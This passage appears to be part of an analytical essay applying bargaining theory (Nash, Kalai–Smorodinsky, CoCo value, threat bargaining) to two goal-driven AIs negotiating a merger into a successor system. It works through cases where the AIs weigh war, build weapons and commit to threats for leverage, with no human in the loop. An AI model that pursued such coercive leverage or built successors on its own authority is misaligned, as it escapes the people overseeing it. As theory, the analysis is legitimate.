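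Nash's rule does better if one compares the AIs' percentage gains and losses. Moving from (60, 80) to (50, 83.3) cuts A's gain by 17% and raises B's by only 4%. Moving instead to (66.7, 66.7) raises A's gain by 11% and cuts B's by 17%. Nash's rule rejects both moves because one AI's percentage loss is larger than the other's percentage gain.

Independence also makes it easier to agree on the menu. Suppose A finds a method that would produce 110 clips if both regions made nothing else. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome would move to about (70.1, 63.8), although nobody proposes to make only clips. A would therefore have reason to improve or exaggerate a best case that it will never use. The Nash solution would stay at (60, 80) until A's best case passed 120 clips.

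Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure about independence but find a weaker condition compelling, that options off the frontier should not affect the choice. In their example, a man awarding grants receives a fourth application that is plainly worse than the other three, and he should choose among those three as if it had never arrived. Both bargaining rules meet this condition as long as the disagreement point does not change. B's ability to destroy 300 of A's clips, which undermined range normalisation, affects neither rule unless B would use it if talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, though, that those who prefer adding utilities can get the same protection by measuring the range or variance over the frontier alone.

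*Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* notes that no rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity while meeting the other standard conditions. Treutlein prefers Nash's rule, partly because of a case in which three parties divide one unit of utility and two of them share a goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the shared goal half, as if only one party held it, while Nash's rule gives it two thirds. This supports Nash's rule only if two AIs with the same goal should get more than one AI would, and an AI that can copy itself would benefit from such a rule.

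### Strength of preference

Because of scale invariance, neither Nash's rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on how much an AI cares about its goal. In Nash's example, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but the units are arbitrary, so this doesn't show that Bill did better.

A human arbitrator might want to know whether A or B cared more, but that can't be determined from their utility functions. A selfish negotiator that cares only a little can also bargain as hard as one that cares a great deal. However, the outcome can depend on how much an AI cares about one issue compared with another. If A and B applied Nash's rule to each region separately, they would split both in half and end up with (50, 50). If they bargain over both regions at once, A gives up region 2 in return for region 1, where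 it has more to gain, and they reach (60, 80). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a defect that the answer depends on how the choices are grouped, but this matters less to AIs that put everything into a single bargain.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection concerns how Nash's rule handles compromise. Maximising the product of expected gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so the rule tends to favour options that give every party something. They imagine James, who is torn between a moral theory that favours spending on poverty and one that favours animal welfare. Even if each theory values every extra dollar equally, splitting his budget can be optimal under the rule. But a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole budget scores just as well, and they doubt that people who want to split the money would be equally content with the toss.

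This objection has little force against a merger of A and B, because A values 50 clips for certain as much as an even chance of 100. Allowing lotteries even helps in Dai's example of the clip and staple AIs, whose goals are all-or-nothing. If both would fail without a deal, Nash's rule gives each project an even chance of being chosen. The AIs could toss a coin first and then build a successor that has only the winner's goal.

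### Neutral, but perhaps not fair

Attitudes to risk do affect the outcome under both rules, and the effect is uncomfortable because a party can get a worse deal for being cautious. Kıbrıs describes a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join, over a tariff between 0 and 1 on the country's imports from the Union. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one, and both get nothing if talks fail. If neither side minds risk, both rules set the tariff at 0.5. If the country dislikes risk, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, Nash's rule lowers the tariff to 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to 0.38.

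The same can happen to A. If its utility were the square root of its clips, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give it 61 clips instead of 66.7. Nash's rule would still give it 60, but only because the frontier has a corner there. Giving less to a party that fears a breakdown makes sense as a prediction, since that party will concede more, but it is much harder to defend as a principle of justice.

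The rules also leave out what each side brought to the deal. They use only the set of possible utilities and the disagreement point, so two negotiations that match in those respects get the same outcome. If A supplied both regions but B could block their use, and both fallbacks were 0, the outcome would be the same as if B had supplied them. Treutlein thinks the size of a party's contribution should matter to fairness. He also rejects the claim that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the fairer of the two. In his view, dividing gains equally makes sense only when the parties share a currency, such as money, that is worth the same to both. If A and B each get two thirds of their best case, the fractions are equal, but there is no common unit for comparing the gains themselves.

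Nash wrote of "fair bargains", but he meant his symmetry condition to express only equal skill at bargaining. That may be enough for two AIs with nothing in common. They need a rule that neither can reject as biased towards the other, and the rule doesn't have to match human ideas about who deserves what.

Both systems must use the same rule, however. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players can cooperate in one way that gives them payoffs of (4, 1) or in another that gives them (2, 2), and get nothing if they choose differently. Maximising the total favours (4, 1), and helping the worse-off player favours (2, 2). Nash's rule favours a fair coin toss between the two, which gives (3, 1.5) on average. Each of these rules is defensible, so developers who train their systems separately could easily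 build in different ones.

In simulations, Stastny and colleagues found that learning algorithms designed to cooperate often failed to do so in games like this. Agents that could switch between principles cooperated significantly more. They still failed sometimes, because an agent that readily adopts its partner's principle is also easy to exploit. A and B could also fail to cooperate if A's developers built it to insist on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B's developers built it to insist on Nash's. A would demand 66.7 clips and B would demand 80 tacks. The regions can't supply both, so the talks would fail and both AIs would get nothing.

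## The view that the odds of winning a conflict set the terms

If the talks fail, A and B could fight over the two regions instead of both ending up with nothing, and the AI more likely to win would have less reason to make concessions. The blogger Scott Alexander applied this idea to mergers in an essay also released as an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018). In his example, humans have built an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. A war would use up resources and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. If both AIs agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of victory, they can skip the war and merge into a successor that makes clips and tacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander calls this a "values handshake" and prefers it to a treaty that divides the territory,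 because the successor can use each resource for whatever it does best.

A similar argument appears in the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 post by cousin_it on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. One participant argued that wars happen only when the sides disagree about the likely result. Sufficiently rational AIs would work out the result and divide their resources in proportion to it, and they would have more to divide because they had avoided the destruction of a war. According to other comments, the AIs could then merge much as Dai had proposed, "with weights determined by bargaining".

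The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, likewise argues that because war is costly and risky, rational states should have reason to look for a settlement they would all prefer to war. But there may be many such settlements, and the odds alone don't determine which one A and B should choose. The AIs may also disagree about the odds, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that failures of information are especially likely in a conflict between AI and humans.

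### Odds used as weights

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning, and the AIs use the odds as weights. A's weight is then 1.5 times B's, and the successor makes 60 clips and 80 tacks. Equal weights would give the same result, so A gains nothing from being stronger. If A's chance is 70%, the ratio is about 2.3 and the successor makes only clips. B would refuse to merge on these terms, because it would get no tacks from the merger and has a 30% chance of winning a war. The outcome switches when A's chance of winning passes two thirds, so A gets 60 clips at 66% and all 100 at 67%.

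The choice of units causes trouble here too. If B counts its tacks in boxes of ten, weights of 60 and 40 leave B with nothing, even though its chance of winning is still 40%.

A and B might instead divide their resources according to the odds. If A took 60% of each region and B took 40%, and they didn't trade, they would end up with (60, 40). That is also the average result of a war that destroys nothing, since A would have a 60% chance of 100 clips and B a 40% chance of 100 tacks. Dividing resources this way wastes the main advantage of merging, because (60, 80) would give B twice as many tacks without reducing A's clips.

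The odds therefore need to enter the bargain in some other way. They can determine what each AI gets if talks fail, or how the AIs divide the gains from agreeing.

### War as the disagreement point

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning and the war would destroy a quarter of what the regions can produce. The winner could then make 75 of whatever it wants, so A expects 0.6 × 75 = 45 clips from fighting and B expects 0.4 × 75 = 30 tacks. The disagreement point is (45, 30), if we take each AI's way of fighting as given and ignore the possibility that it might choose a strategy just to hurt the other.

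Both AIs prefer any point on the frontier between (45, 85) and (85, 30) to war. The odds have ruled out the two ends of the frontier, but A could still get anything from 45 to 85 clips. A neutral bargaining rule can settle the rest. If A gets c clips, and c is at least 60, B can get 200 − 2c tacks. Nash's rule therefore maximises

(c − 45) × (170 − 2c)

The maximum is at c = 65, which gives (65, 70). A could gain at most 40 clips and B at most 55 tacks. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each the same share of its maximum gain, about 59%, so the outcome is about (68.7, 62.6).

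If A's chance of winning rises from 60% to 70%, Nash's rule moves the deal from (65, 70) to about (70.6, 58.8), so B loses only part of what it had. Both outcomes lie on the straight edge of the frontier where A's weight is always twice B's, so the weights don't change. A's odds determine only the division, which the agreement has to state separately.

The destructiveness of the war also matters, because a stronger AI gains less from its strength when war would destroy more. If the war destroyed nothing, the disagreement point would be (60, 40) and Nash's rule would give (70, 60). If it destroyed half of the output, the disagreement point would be (30, 20) and the rule would give (60, 80), the same result as when both fallbacks are zero.

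Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, expresses this in one formula for two sides that want the same divisible resource and don't mind risk. If a fraction s of the resource would survive a war and A's chance of winning is p, the standard symmetric bargaining solutions, including Nash's and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, give A

s × p + (1 − s) × ½

With s = 0.75 and p = 0.6, A gets 57.5% of the resource. Skaperdas also shows that dividing by the odds alone, which would give A 60%, is only one of the divisions that leave both sides better off than war.

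Commenters in the LessWrong thread give both kinds of answer without distinguishing them. Some of the advice is to divide in proportion to the odds. One comment instead considers an AI that could certainly defeat a paperclip maximiser but would lose X resources doing so, and recommends that it merge and spend X/2 on paperclips. If A were certain to win, dividing by the odds would leave B with nothing. Under the X/2 rule, A would avoid losing 25 clips and give up half of that saving, or 12.5 clips, so that B could have 25 tacks. Nash's rule also picks this outcome, (87.5, 25), when the disagreement point is (75, 0).

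### Bargaining power from patience

Power could also enter through the exponents that economists add to Nash's rule when bargaining power is unequal. This version, the asymmetric Nash solution, maximises

(A's gain)^α × (B's gain)^(1−α)

Here α is A's bargaining power, and α = ½ gives the ordinary Nash solution. An exponent of 0.7 has a much milder effect than a weight of 70%. If both fallbacks are zero, the exponent leads to (70, 60), while the weight leads to (100, 0). The exponent's effect also doesn't depend on how B counts its tacks.

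It isn't obvious that α should equal A's chance of winning a war. In the best-known derivation, which uses Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, α depends on how patient the parties are. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a version in which the talks can't collapse, but each party prefers to have its share sooner.

Suppose each round of delay makes A's clips worth 1% less to it and B's tacks worth 3% less. B will accept an offer if it gets at least 97% of the tacks it would ask for in the next round. A, in the same way, will accept 99% of the clips it would ask for. Only one pair of offers fits both conditions: A offers about (75.6, 48.9), and B would offer about (74.8, 50.4). If A goes first, B accepts immediately, since waiting would gain it nothing. As the rounds get shorter, and the cost of each round shrinks with them, the two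 offers meet at about (75, 50). That is the asymmetric Nash solution with

α = B's rate of loss / (A's rate of loss + B's rate of loss) = 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75

An AI with an excellent chance of winning a war could have little bargaining power if it was in a hurry, for instance because a rival was growing. If each round of delay reduced each party's payoff by a fixed amount instead of a percentage, the party that lost less per round would get all or nearly all of the surplus, even if the difference was tiny.

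### When the possibility of war changes the terms

Rubinstein's model also raises a problem for the disagreement point of (45, 30). Binmore and colleagues distinguish between talks that go on forever, talks that some outside event interrupts, and talks that one party chooses to leave. They argue that the disagreement point should be what the parties get if they keep refusing each other's offers, taking into account any risk of interruption. What a party could get by leaving matters only if it is more than the party would get from the bargain. If that is true of only one party, that party gets exactly what it could have had by leaving, and the other gets the rest.

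Suppose A and B are equally patient and produce nothing while they haggle. They will agree on (60, 80). Giving either AI the option to start a war doesn't change this deal, because A would expect only 45 clips from war and B only 30 tacks. A's threat to fight isn't believable when it can get 60 clips by continuing to talk. But if they settle because talks might collapse into a war that neither chose, the disagreement point is (45, 30) and A gets 65 clips.

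The table compares these cases with using the odds as weights. In each row, war would destroy a quarter of the output.

| A's chance of winning | Expected result of war | Odds used as weights | War if talks collapse (Nash) | War only if an AI chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | (45, 30) | (60, 80) | (65, 70) | (60, 80) |
| 70% | (52.5, 22.5) | (100, 0) | (70.6, 58.8) | (60, 80) |
| 90% | (67.5, 7.5) | (100, 0) | (81.9, 36.3) | (67.5, 65) |

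When war is a choice, A's strength matters only once its chance of winning exceeds 80%, because it then expects more than 60 clips from fighting. Binmore and colleagues warn that this result is fragile. It holds if a party can leave only after refusing an offer. If a party that makes an offer can leave as soon as the other refuses it, several outcomes become possible, and in some of them a final ultimatum is believable. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten also reached very different conclusions about outside options from a somewhat different model.

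If the AIs are already fighting while they negotiate, the disagreement point should reflect what each gets during the fighting. Binmore and colleagues make the same point about wage talks during a strike.

### Agreement in the shadow of conflict

Nash's rule lets A's military strength raise its fallback, but then treats the two AIs as equals when dividing the gains from peace. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, argue that the strength that would decide a conflict should also affect how those gains are divided.

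In one example, two siblings dispute an inheritance of ten euros. If they went to court, legal costs would take seven euros, the sibling with the better lawyer would get two, and the other would get one. Since neither would accept less than that, they can agree on those three euros immediately and argue only about the other seven. But if they went to court over the seven, the stronger sibling would again get twice as much, so they can agree on part of that money too. Repeating the argument leaves less and less in dispute, until the stronger sibling has 6.67 euros and the weaker has 3.33. Nash's rule would instead divide the seven euros equally, leaving the stronger sibling with 5.50 and the weaker with 4.50.

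The formal argument needs only one axiom, that removing options that are worse than conflict for at least one party should not change the agreement. In Nash's framework this axiom has little effect, because the disagreement point stays fixed. Esteban and Sákovics instead recalculate the result of conflict each time the stakes shrink.

A and B would first secure (45, 30). At most 40 more clips or 55 more tacks would still be available. If they fought over these, with the same odds and the same rate of destruction, A would expect another 18 clips and B another 16.5 tacks, bringing them to (63, 46.5). Further rounds lead to (71.25, 57.5), so A does better than under either neutral rule.

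The best argument for something like Alexander's 60–40 mix applies when the frontier is a single straight line and the rate of destruction is constant. The parties then divide everything in proportion to what they would get from conflict. With odds of 60–40 in A's favor, A gets 60% whether war would destroy a tenth of the resource or nine tenths. Esteban and Sákovics show that this division is an asymmetric Nash solution whose exponents are in the same proportion, so α equals A's chance of winning in this case.

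The argument works only if the parties keep their partial agreements even when they fight about the rest. Esteban and Sákovics point out that countries at war sometimes accept limits, such as not bombing civilian targets. The assumption is less convincing for a war that one AI would not survive. If A won, nobody would be left to make it respect the 30 tacks that B had already secured, so B couldn't treat them as safe while it bargained over the rest.

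### Paying for better odds

When the odds affect the terms, each AI has a reason to improve its odds before the talks. In Skaperdas's model, a side's chance of winning is its share of all the arms. If two equal sides expect to divide a resource by the odds, each will spend a quarter of the resource's value on arms. The odds remain 50–50, so they get the same division as if neither had armed, but together they have spent half the value. If they instead used a symmetric bargaining solution and war would destroy a quarter of the resource, each would spend three sixteenths of its value. If they expected an equal split whatever happened, they would spend nothing.

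Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) found a similar pattern in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, which compares three rules. When the two sides are similar, the egalitarian rule of equal gains leads to the most arming and the worst outcome for both. Both do best under a rule that leaves each side short of its own best possible deal by the same amount, because the result of conflict affects that rule's terms least. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule falls in between, and Nash's rule behaved most like it in simulations. When the sides are very different, no rule is best for both. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds that when the gains from trade are large, some rules can support peace without any arms, while Nash's rule always leads to some arming.

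A participant in the LessWrong thread argued that a paperclip maximiser would build weapons to get better terms. Someone replied that it wouldn't need to, because the AIs would predict the result of an arms race and the resources it would use, and include both in the bargain. That could work for AIs that meet before they arm and can commit to the deal. Skaperdas and his colleagues assume that the sides can't enforce limits on arms. This is more realistic for AIs that develop separately and expect to negotiate later, because they may already have spent resources on weapons by the time they meet.

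## The view that threats set the terms

The disagreement point of (45, 30) came from a war in which each AI simply tried to win. But if the disagreement point affects the deal, each AI has a reason to plan a different kind of war. B could commit to wrecking whatever A builds, even if this didn't increase B's own output. A would then lose more if bargaining broke down, and might settle for fewer clips.

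In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash took the disagreement point as given. Later, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), he let the parties choose what they would do to each other if the talks failed.

### Nash's two stages

In the first stage of Nash's model, each AI commits to a threat, which is a plan for what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats together determine what each AI would get in that case, known as the disagreement point. In the second stage, the AIs bargain, and they must carry out their threats if they fail to agree. Nash assumed an umpire who enforces both deals and threats, because a party usually would not want to carry out its threat and must "be compelled" to do so. The model does not establish whether AIs could bind themselves in this way.

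The economist Eric van Damme explains the bargaining stage in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). Each side demands a level of utility. If the demands are compatible, both sides get what they asked for, and otherwise the threats take effect. This game has too many solutions. With a disagreement point of (45, 30), A could ask for 65 clips and B for 70 tacks, or A for 75 and B for 50, and in either case neither AI could gain by changing its demand. Nash therefore added a little uncertainty about which demands are compatible, so that asking for more raises the risk of a breakdown. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, only the Nash solution remains, here (65, 70).

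Both AIs can work out beforehand which deal each pair of threats would lead to, so in choosing threats they are in effect choosing a point on the frontier, where more for A always means less for B. Both want a deal, but their interests in the choice of threats are completely opposed. The threat stage is therefore effectively a zero-sum game, so it has a definite value. A has a threat that guarantees it a certain result whatever B threatens, and B has a threat that prevents A from getting more, though either may have to choose at random among several plans. Games that mix common and opposed interests often have several equilibria with different payoffs, but Treutlein notes that in Nash's two-player game the threat point exists and is unique.

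Nash also derived the result from axioms, adding two to his original four. One requires each party to have a best threat, and the other prevents a party from improving its deal by giving up some of its strategies.

### What a threat is worth

Side payments make the arithmetic simple. Suppose the AIs also hold plenty of energy, which the successor can spend on either goal, and one unit of it is worth as much to A as a clip and as much to B as a tack. Both then want the largest joint total, which is 140 at (60, 80), because they can use energy to divide it however they like. Nash's rule gives each AI its fallback plus half of what they gain by agreeing. If S is the joint total and dA and dB are the fallbacks, then

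A's payoff = dA + (S − dA − dB)/2 = (S + dA − dB)/2

and B gets (S − dA + dB)/2. With fallbacks of 45 and 30, A gets 77.5 and B gets 62.5. The successor makes 60 clips and 80 tacks, and it spends 17.5 units of B's energy on A's goal.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) point out in *Cooperative strategic games* that only the gap between the fallbacks matters, since S is fixed. A wants to widen the gap and B wants to narrow it. B can do this equally well by raising its own fallback or by lowering A's.

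Suppose B has a weapon that would cut A's fallback by 20 clips without reducing B's own. The disagreement point becomes (25, 30), so A gets 67.5 and B gets 72.5. B gains 10 units, half the damage it threatens, without using the weapon.

Without side payments, the weapon moves the outcome from (65, 70) to (60, 80), and the first 10 clips of threatened damage are enough to do this. The outcome then stays at (60, 80), the corner of the frontier, until A's fallback drops below −90. If B could destroy the 300 clips that A has stored elsewhere, A's fallback would be −255 and Nash's rule would pick (0, 100). A would keep its stored clips but get nothing from the two regions. Range normalisation gave the same result merely because the destruction was possible, whereas Nash's rule requires B to commit itself to carrying it out.

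Most threats, if carried out, would also hurt the AI that makes them. If a threat would hurt its maker by x and the other side by y, the formula gives the maker an extra (y − x)/2. A threat therefore benefits its maker when it would hurt the other side more.

Letting threats set the terms can favour the weaker side. B would probably lose a war, but suppose it could threaten to ruin both regions and leave both AIs with nothing. B would lose 30 if it carried out the threat and A would lose 45, so making the threat raises B's share by 7.5 to 70, half of the 140. A threat that would hurt both by the same amount would not change the division.

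Now suppose B has only the weapon, and A can plan a sabotage campaign that would lower A's payoff by 5 and B's by 15. The table shows the deal that results from each pair of plans, with A's payoff first.

| | B plans only to win | B plans to use the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A plans only to win | (77.5, 62.5) | (67.5, 72.5) |
| A plans sabotage | (82.5, 57.5) | (72.5, 67.5) |

A gets 5 more by planning sabotage and B gets 10 more by planning to use the weapon, whatever the other does, so both do and they end up at (72.5, 67.5). The total is still 140, but if a misunderstanding made the talks break down, they would now be left with (20, 15) instead of (45, 30).

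A party can also do worse in this kind of bargaining than it would without bargaining. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, one party can allow or block a project. If it allows the project, the second party chooses between payoffs of (1, 5) and (2, 4), with the first party's payoff listed first. If it blocks the project, both get nothing. Without bargaining, the first party would allow the project, since 1 or 2 is better than 0, and the second would choose (1, 5). With binding threats and side payments, the first party threatens to block the project, and each party gets 3.

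In a variant, the second party can make blocking reduce the first party's payoff by 1 unit, and the split becomes 2.5 and 3.5. An older method by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, based on what each party can guarantee itself, gives 3.5 and 2.5 in both versions because it doesn't account for how much the threat would hurt the party making it.

### The CoCo value

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) derives the same division in a different way. It shows that any game between two parties who can make side payments is the sum of two simpler games. In the cooperative game, both parties receive the average of their original payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive game, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one party's gain is the other's loss. A party's *CoCo value*, short for cooperative-competitive value,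 is the highest payoff in the cooperative game plus that party's value in the competitive game.

Their example has two hot-dog sellers in a beach town. Each chooses between the beach, which has 200 customers, and the airport, which has 80. If both choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Seller 1 makes $3 per customer and seller 2 makes $1.

| Seller 1 at | Seller 2 at | Profits | Cooperative game, each | Competitive game |
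|---|---|---|---|---|
| airport | airport | (120, 40) | 80 | (40, −40) |
| airport | beach | (240, 200) | 220 | (20, −20) |
| beach | airport | (600, 80) | 340 | (260, −260) |
| beach | beach | (300, 100) | 200 | (100, −100) |

The sellers earn the most together, an average of 340 each, when seller 1 works at the beach and seller 2 works at the airport. In the competitive game, seller 1 does better at the beach wherever seller 2 goes. Seller 2 does best by going there too, which limits seller 1's advantage to 100. The CoCo value is therefore 340 + 100 = 440 for seller 1 and 340 − 100 = 240 for seller 2. To reach these payoffs, seller 1 works at the beach and pays seller 2 $160 to work at the airport. Both do better than they would without an agreement, when seller 1 would get 300 and seller 2 would get 100.

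The sellers use the competitive game only to calculate how much one pays the other, without actually playing it. If they could make binding agreements but not payments, under Nash's rule they would toss a coin for the beach and earn average profits of $420 and $140. Together they would earn $120 less than with payments, because the less efficient seller would sometimes get the larger crowd.

The cooperative game is worth 70 each to A and B. Their fallbacks are 45 and 30, so A gains half the gap, 7.5, and B loses the same amount, which again gives a CoCo value of (77.5, 62.5). *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) reports that all the major solutions for variable threats coincide when two parties know the payoffs and can make side payments. The frontier is then a straight line along which one party loses exactly what the other gains, so the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky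 and egalitarian rules all divide the gains equally. A and B would no longer have to argue over whether A should get 60 clips or 66.7, but they would need something like energy that both value at the same constant rate, and enough of it to make the payments.

The CoCo value can also be calculated when the parties know different things. In *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010), one hot-dog seller makes 20 cents per hot dog but knows whether it will be sunny, while the other makes $2 and doesn't know. Acting separately, they expect to earn $10.30 and $88, respectively. If they share the forecast and the seller with the $2 profit always goes where there are more customers, they expect $182 in total, and the CoCo value gives the one with the forecast $55. Because both sellers get equal shares of the cooperative game, neither gains in that game by lying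 about the weather. An AI with poor factories and good information could similarly do well in a merger, but Kalai and Kalai's method for making honesty worthwhile works only if the parties can check certain abilities or payoffs.

Kalai and Kalai prove that only the CoCo value satisfies five conditions:

- The parties get the largest possible total.
- A party that does better than the other in every possible outcome also ends up with more.
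- A fixed bonus for one party raises its value by exactly that bonus.
- Adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.
- Gaining a new strategy never makes a party worse off.

They defend the last condition by imagining an arbiter, who should reward the parties for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, since more options can increase the total. This argument makes sense if the new option is a better place to sell hot dogs, but it is much less attractive if the option is a weapon.

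*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes a game in which one party has an advantage that is easy to miss. The first party chooses a row of outcomes and the second chooses a column. The first row contains (2, 1) and (−1, −2), and the second contains (−2, −1) and (1, 2). The first party has the advantage because it can always choose the first row, which puts it 1 unit ahead whatever the second party does. Their positions otherwise look the same, because the set of possible outcomes is symmetric and each party can guarantee itself an average of 0. With side payments, the best total is 3, of which the first party gets 2 and the second gets 1.

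### Finding the weights and the threats together

Without side payments, a side has no obvious way to tell whether a threat would hurt the other side more than itself. Suppose B's only threat is a way of fighting in which A would lose 10 clips and B would lose 15 tacks. If a clip counts the same as a tack, B would lose more than A, so the threat isn't worth making. If a clip counts as two tacks, A would lose the equivalent of 20 tacks, so the threat is worth making. B therefore needs the weights before it can choose its threat, but the weights depend on the outcome, which the threats help to determine.

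Harsanyi solved this problem in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963), which also covers larger groups and the coalitions within them. Hart (1994) describes the idea as first assuming that certain weights make the utilities comparable, and then requiring them to be the right weights at the solution that results. For two AIs, the weights, threats and outcome have to satisfy three conditions at the same time:

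1. The outcome maximises the weighted sum of the AIs' utilities.
2. Each AI's threat is its best one in the zero-sum game over A's weighted fallback minus B's.
3. The AIs' gains over their fallbacks are equal once multiplied by their weights.

We can find the solution for A and B by trial and error, starting with equal weights. B then doesn't use its threat, so A should get 77.5 and B 62.5. The regions can't supply this, because making 77.5 clips leaves room for only 45 tacks. Equal weights would produce 60 clips and 80 tacks, which gives A too little, so A's weight has to rise.

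If a clip now counts as two tacks, the best weighted total is 200, which every point between (60, 80) and (100, 0) achieves. B does use its threat, because that lowers A's weighted advantage from 2 × 45 − 30 = 60 to 2 × 35 − 15 = 55. A should get (200 + 55)/2 = 127.5 in weighted terms, or 63.75 clips, and B should get the remaining 72.5 tacks. The point (63.75, 72.5) is on the frontier, in the stretch where a clip is worth two tacks, so all three conditions hold. B's threat has gained it 2.5 tacks, which it would have given up if it had counted clips and tacks equally.

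The costless weapon affects the weights more directly. With fallbacks of (25, 30), the outcome is (60, 80), so the gains are 35 clips and 50 tacks. The third condition then sets A's weight at 50/35, or about 1.43, times B's, down from twice B's without the weapon. As under Nash's rule, the outcome doesn't depend on the units.

Harsanyi's solution for two parties is the Nash solution when the disagreement point is fixed, and the CoCo value when the parties can make side payments. It therefore provides most of what one would want from a theory of merger weights, since it ties the weights to the AIs' goals and options without needing a common scale from outside. It also makes the weights depend on what each AI could do to the other.

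### Paying for the power to do harm

The main defence of this view is that it describes what rational parties would do, whether or not we like the result. If A knows that B is committed to using its weapon, A will take this into account, so a theory that leaves the weapon out will predict the wrong deal. Kohlberg and Neyman list real cases in which people can profit from being able to cause trouble. A small lender in a group can obstruct a debt restructuring, and a city employee can make construction permits expensive to get.

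They also suggest using the theory to design better rules. Suppose an official can withhold a permit worth $100,000 to a builder. If withholding it costs the official nothing, the formula predicts a bribe of $50,000. An expected fine of $40,000 for withholding it would lower the predicted bribe to $30,000. But AIs powerful enough to merge on their own terms may have nobody above them to impose a fine.

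We may also dislike threats partly because we already live under agreements that forbid many of them. Two AIs that have just met may have no such agreement, and they might have to bargain to get one. If an AI cares about the other's welfare, its utility function already includes that concern, so the harm it threatens would also lower its own utility.

The objection is that if AIs expect to bargain this way, they will look for new ways to hurt each other. In the arms races of Skaperdas's model, weapons help a side win the disputed resource. Under the CoCo value, a weapon that could never win anything is still worth half the net damage it could do. Suppose that before the talks, A and B can each give up 4 units to gain a way to cut the other's fallback by 20 without lowering their own. If only B does this, its final payoff rises from 62.5 to 68.5 and A's falls from 77.5 to 67.5. A would then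 do better to do the same. Once both have done so, the gap between the fallbacks returns to 15, and A and B end up with 73.5 and 58.5, each 4 units less than if neither had acted.

In Nash's model, B wouldn't have to build the weapon before the talks if it could build it after they failed and had committed itself to doing so. The waste might then be small, but B would still benefit from finding out how to build the weapon, and A would still benefit from discovering a worse threat.

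The CoCo value also treats a threat and a refusal to help alike, because it depends only on the payoffs. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, one party can take an action that costs it $1 and brings the other $101. The CoCo value gives each of them $50, so the second party pays the first $51 to act. Few people would call that extortion. The party that threatened to block the project was also paid for its consent, but it would have allowed the project anyway if nobody had been willing to pay. The ROSE value, a rival division proposed by the writer Diffractor, does not reward a party for gaining a way to hurt the other without harming itself.

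The theory is most convincing as a prediction when both AIs can make binding threats and respond to them as Nash assumed. A's best threat guarantees A a good deal only if B adjusts its demands in response. If B would reject any deal that A had improved for itself by making threats, A would gain nothing by planning sabotage. Kalai and Kalai add that the parties may be unable to calculate the value of a very complicated contest, such as chess. A war between advanced AIs would probably be harder to analyse than chess.

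The theory also puts an AI at a disadvantage if it cares about many things that others can damage. A's 300 stored clips gave B something to threaten, and A would have been safer if it had never made them.

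## The view that threats made only to extract concessions should count for nothing

A's 300 stored clips made it a target only because B expected A to make concessions to protect them. If A never made concessions to prevent pointless harm, B would gain nothing from its weapon and have no reason to develop it. Some writers on AI bargaining therefore argue that AIs should ignore threats made only to extract concessions. If A and B had both ignored such threats, neither would have given up 4 units to develop a new way to hurt the other.

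This view needs a way to tell threats from other warnings of harm. B's plan to fight for the regions hurts A, but it is not a threat in this sense, because B expects 30 tacks from the war and would have a reason to fight even if it could not influence A's offer. A landlord's warning of eviction is not a threat either, because a landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying can let the flat to someone else. B's plan to use the weapon is a threat, because the weapon produces no tacks and B would plan to use it only to get better terms.

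### Why more options can hurt

Kalai and Kalai's five conditions lead to the CoCo value, which rewards a party for half the net damage it could do. Anyone who wants to stop rewarding such damage has to drop at least one of the five. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor (2022) drops the condition that gaining a new strategy never makes a party worse off.

The proof of the CoCo value relies on this disputed condition. Suppose B's only move were to fight and fire its weapon. If A had a button that gave both AIs their CoCo values, A would press it, because every other reply would be worse for A. By the condition, giving B its other moves back can't leave B worse off. Removing A's button changes nothing, because A and B could reach the same result without it. B must therefore get at least its CoCo value. The same argument applies to A, and since the two values add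 up to the joint total, neither AI can get more.

The weak step in the argument is the one that restores B's other options. A might sensibly give something up to stop a machine that an accident had locked into firing, but it doesn't follow that A should make concessions to B, which can decide not to fire.

The game of Chicken shows how an extra option can hurt the player who has it. Two drivers head towards each other, and each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. If one car was built without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. Once that car has a wheel, the opponent can demand that its driver swerve some of the time. Kalai and Kalai accept that the condition fails when players act separately, and defend it only as a principle for an arbiter.

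### An equilibrium as the fallback

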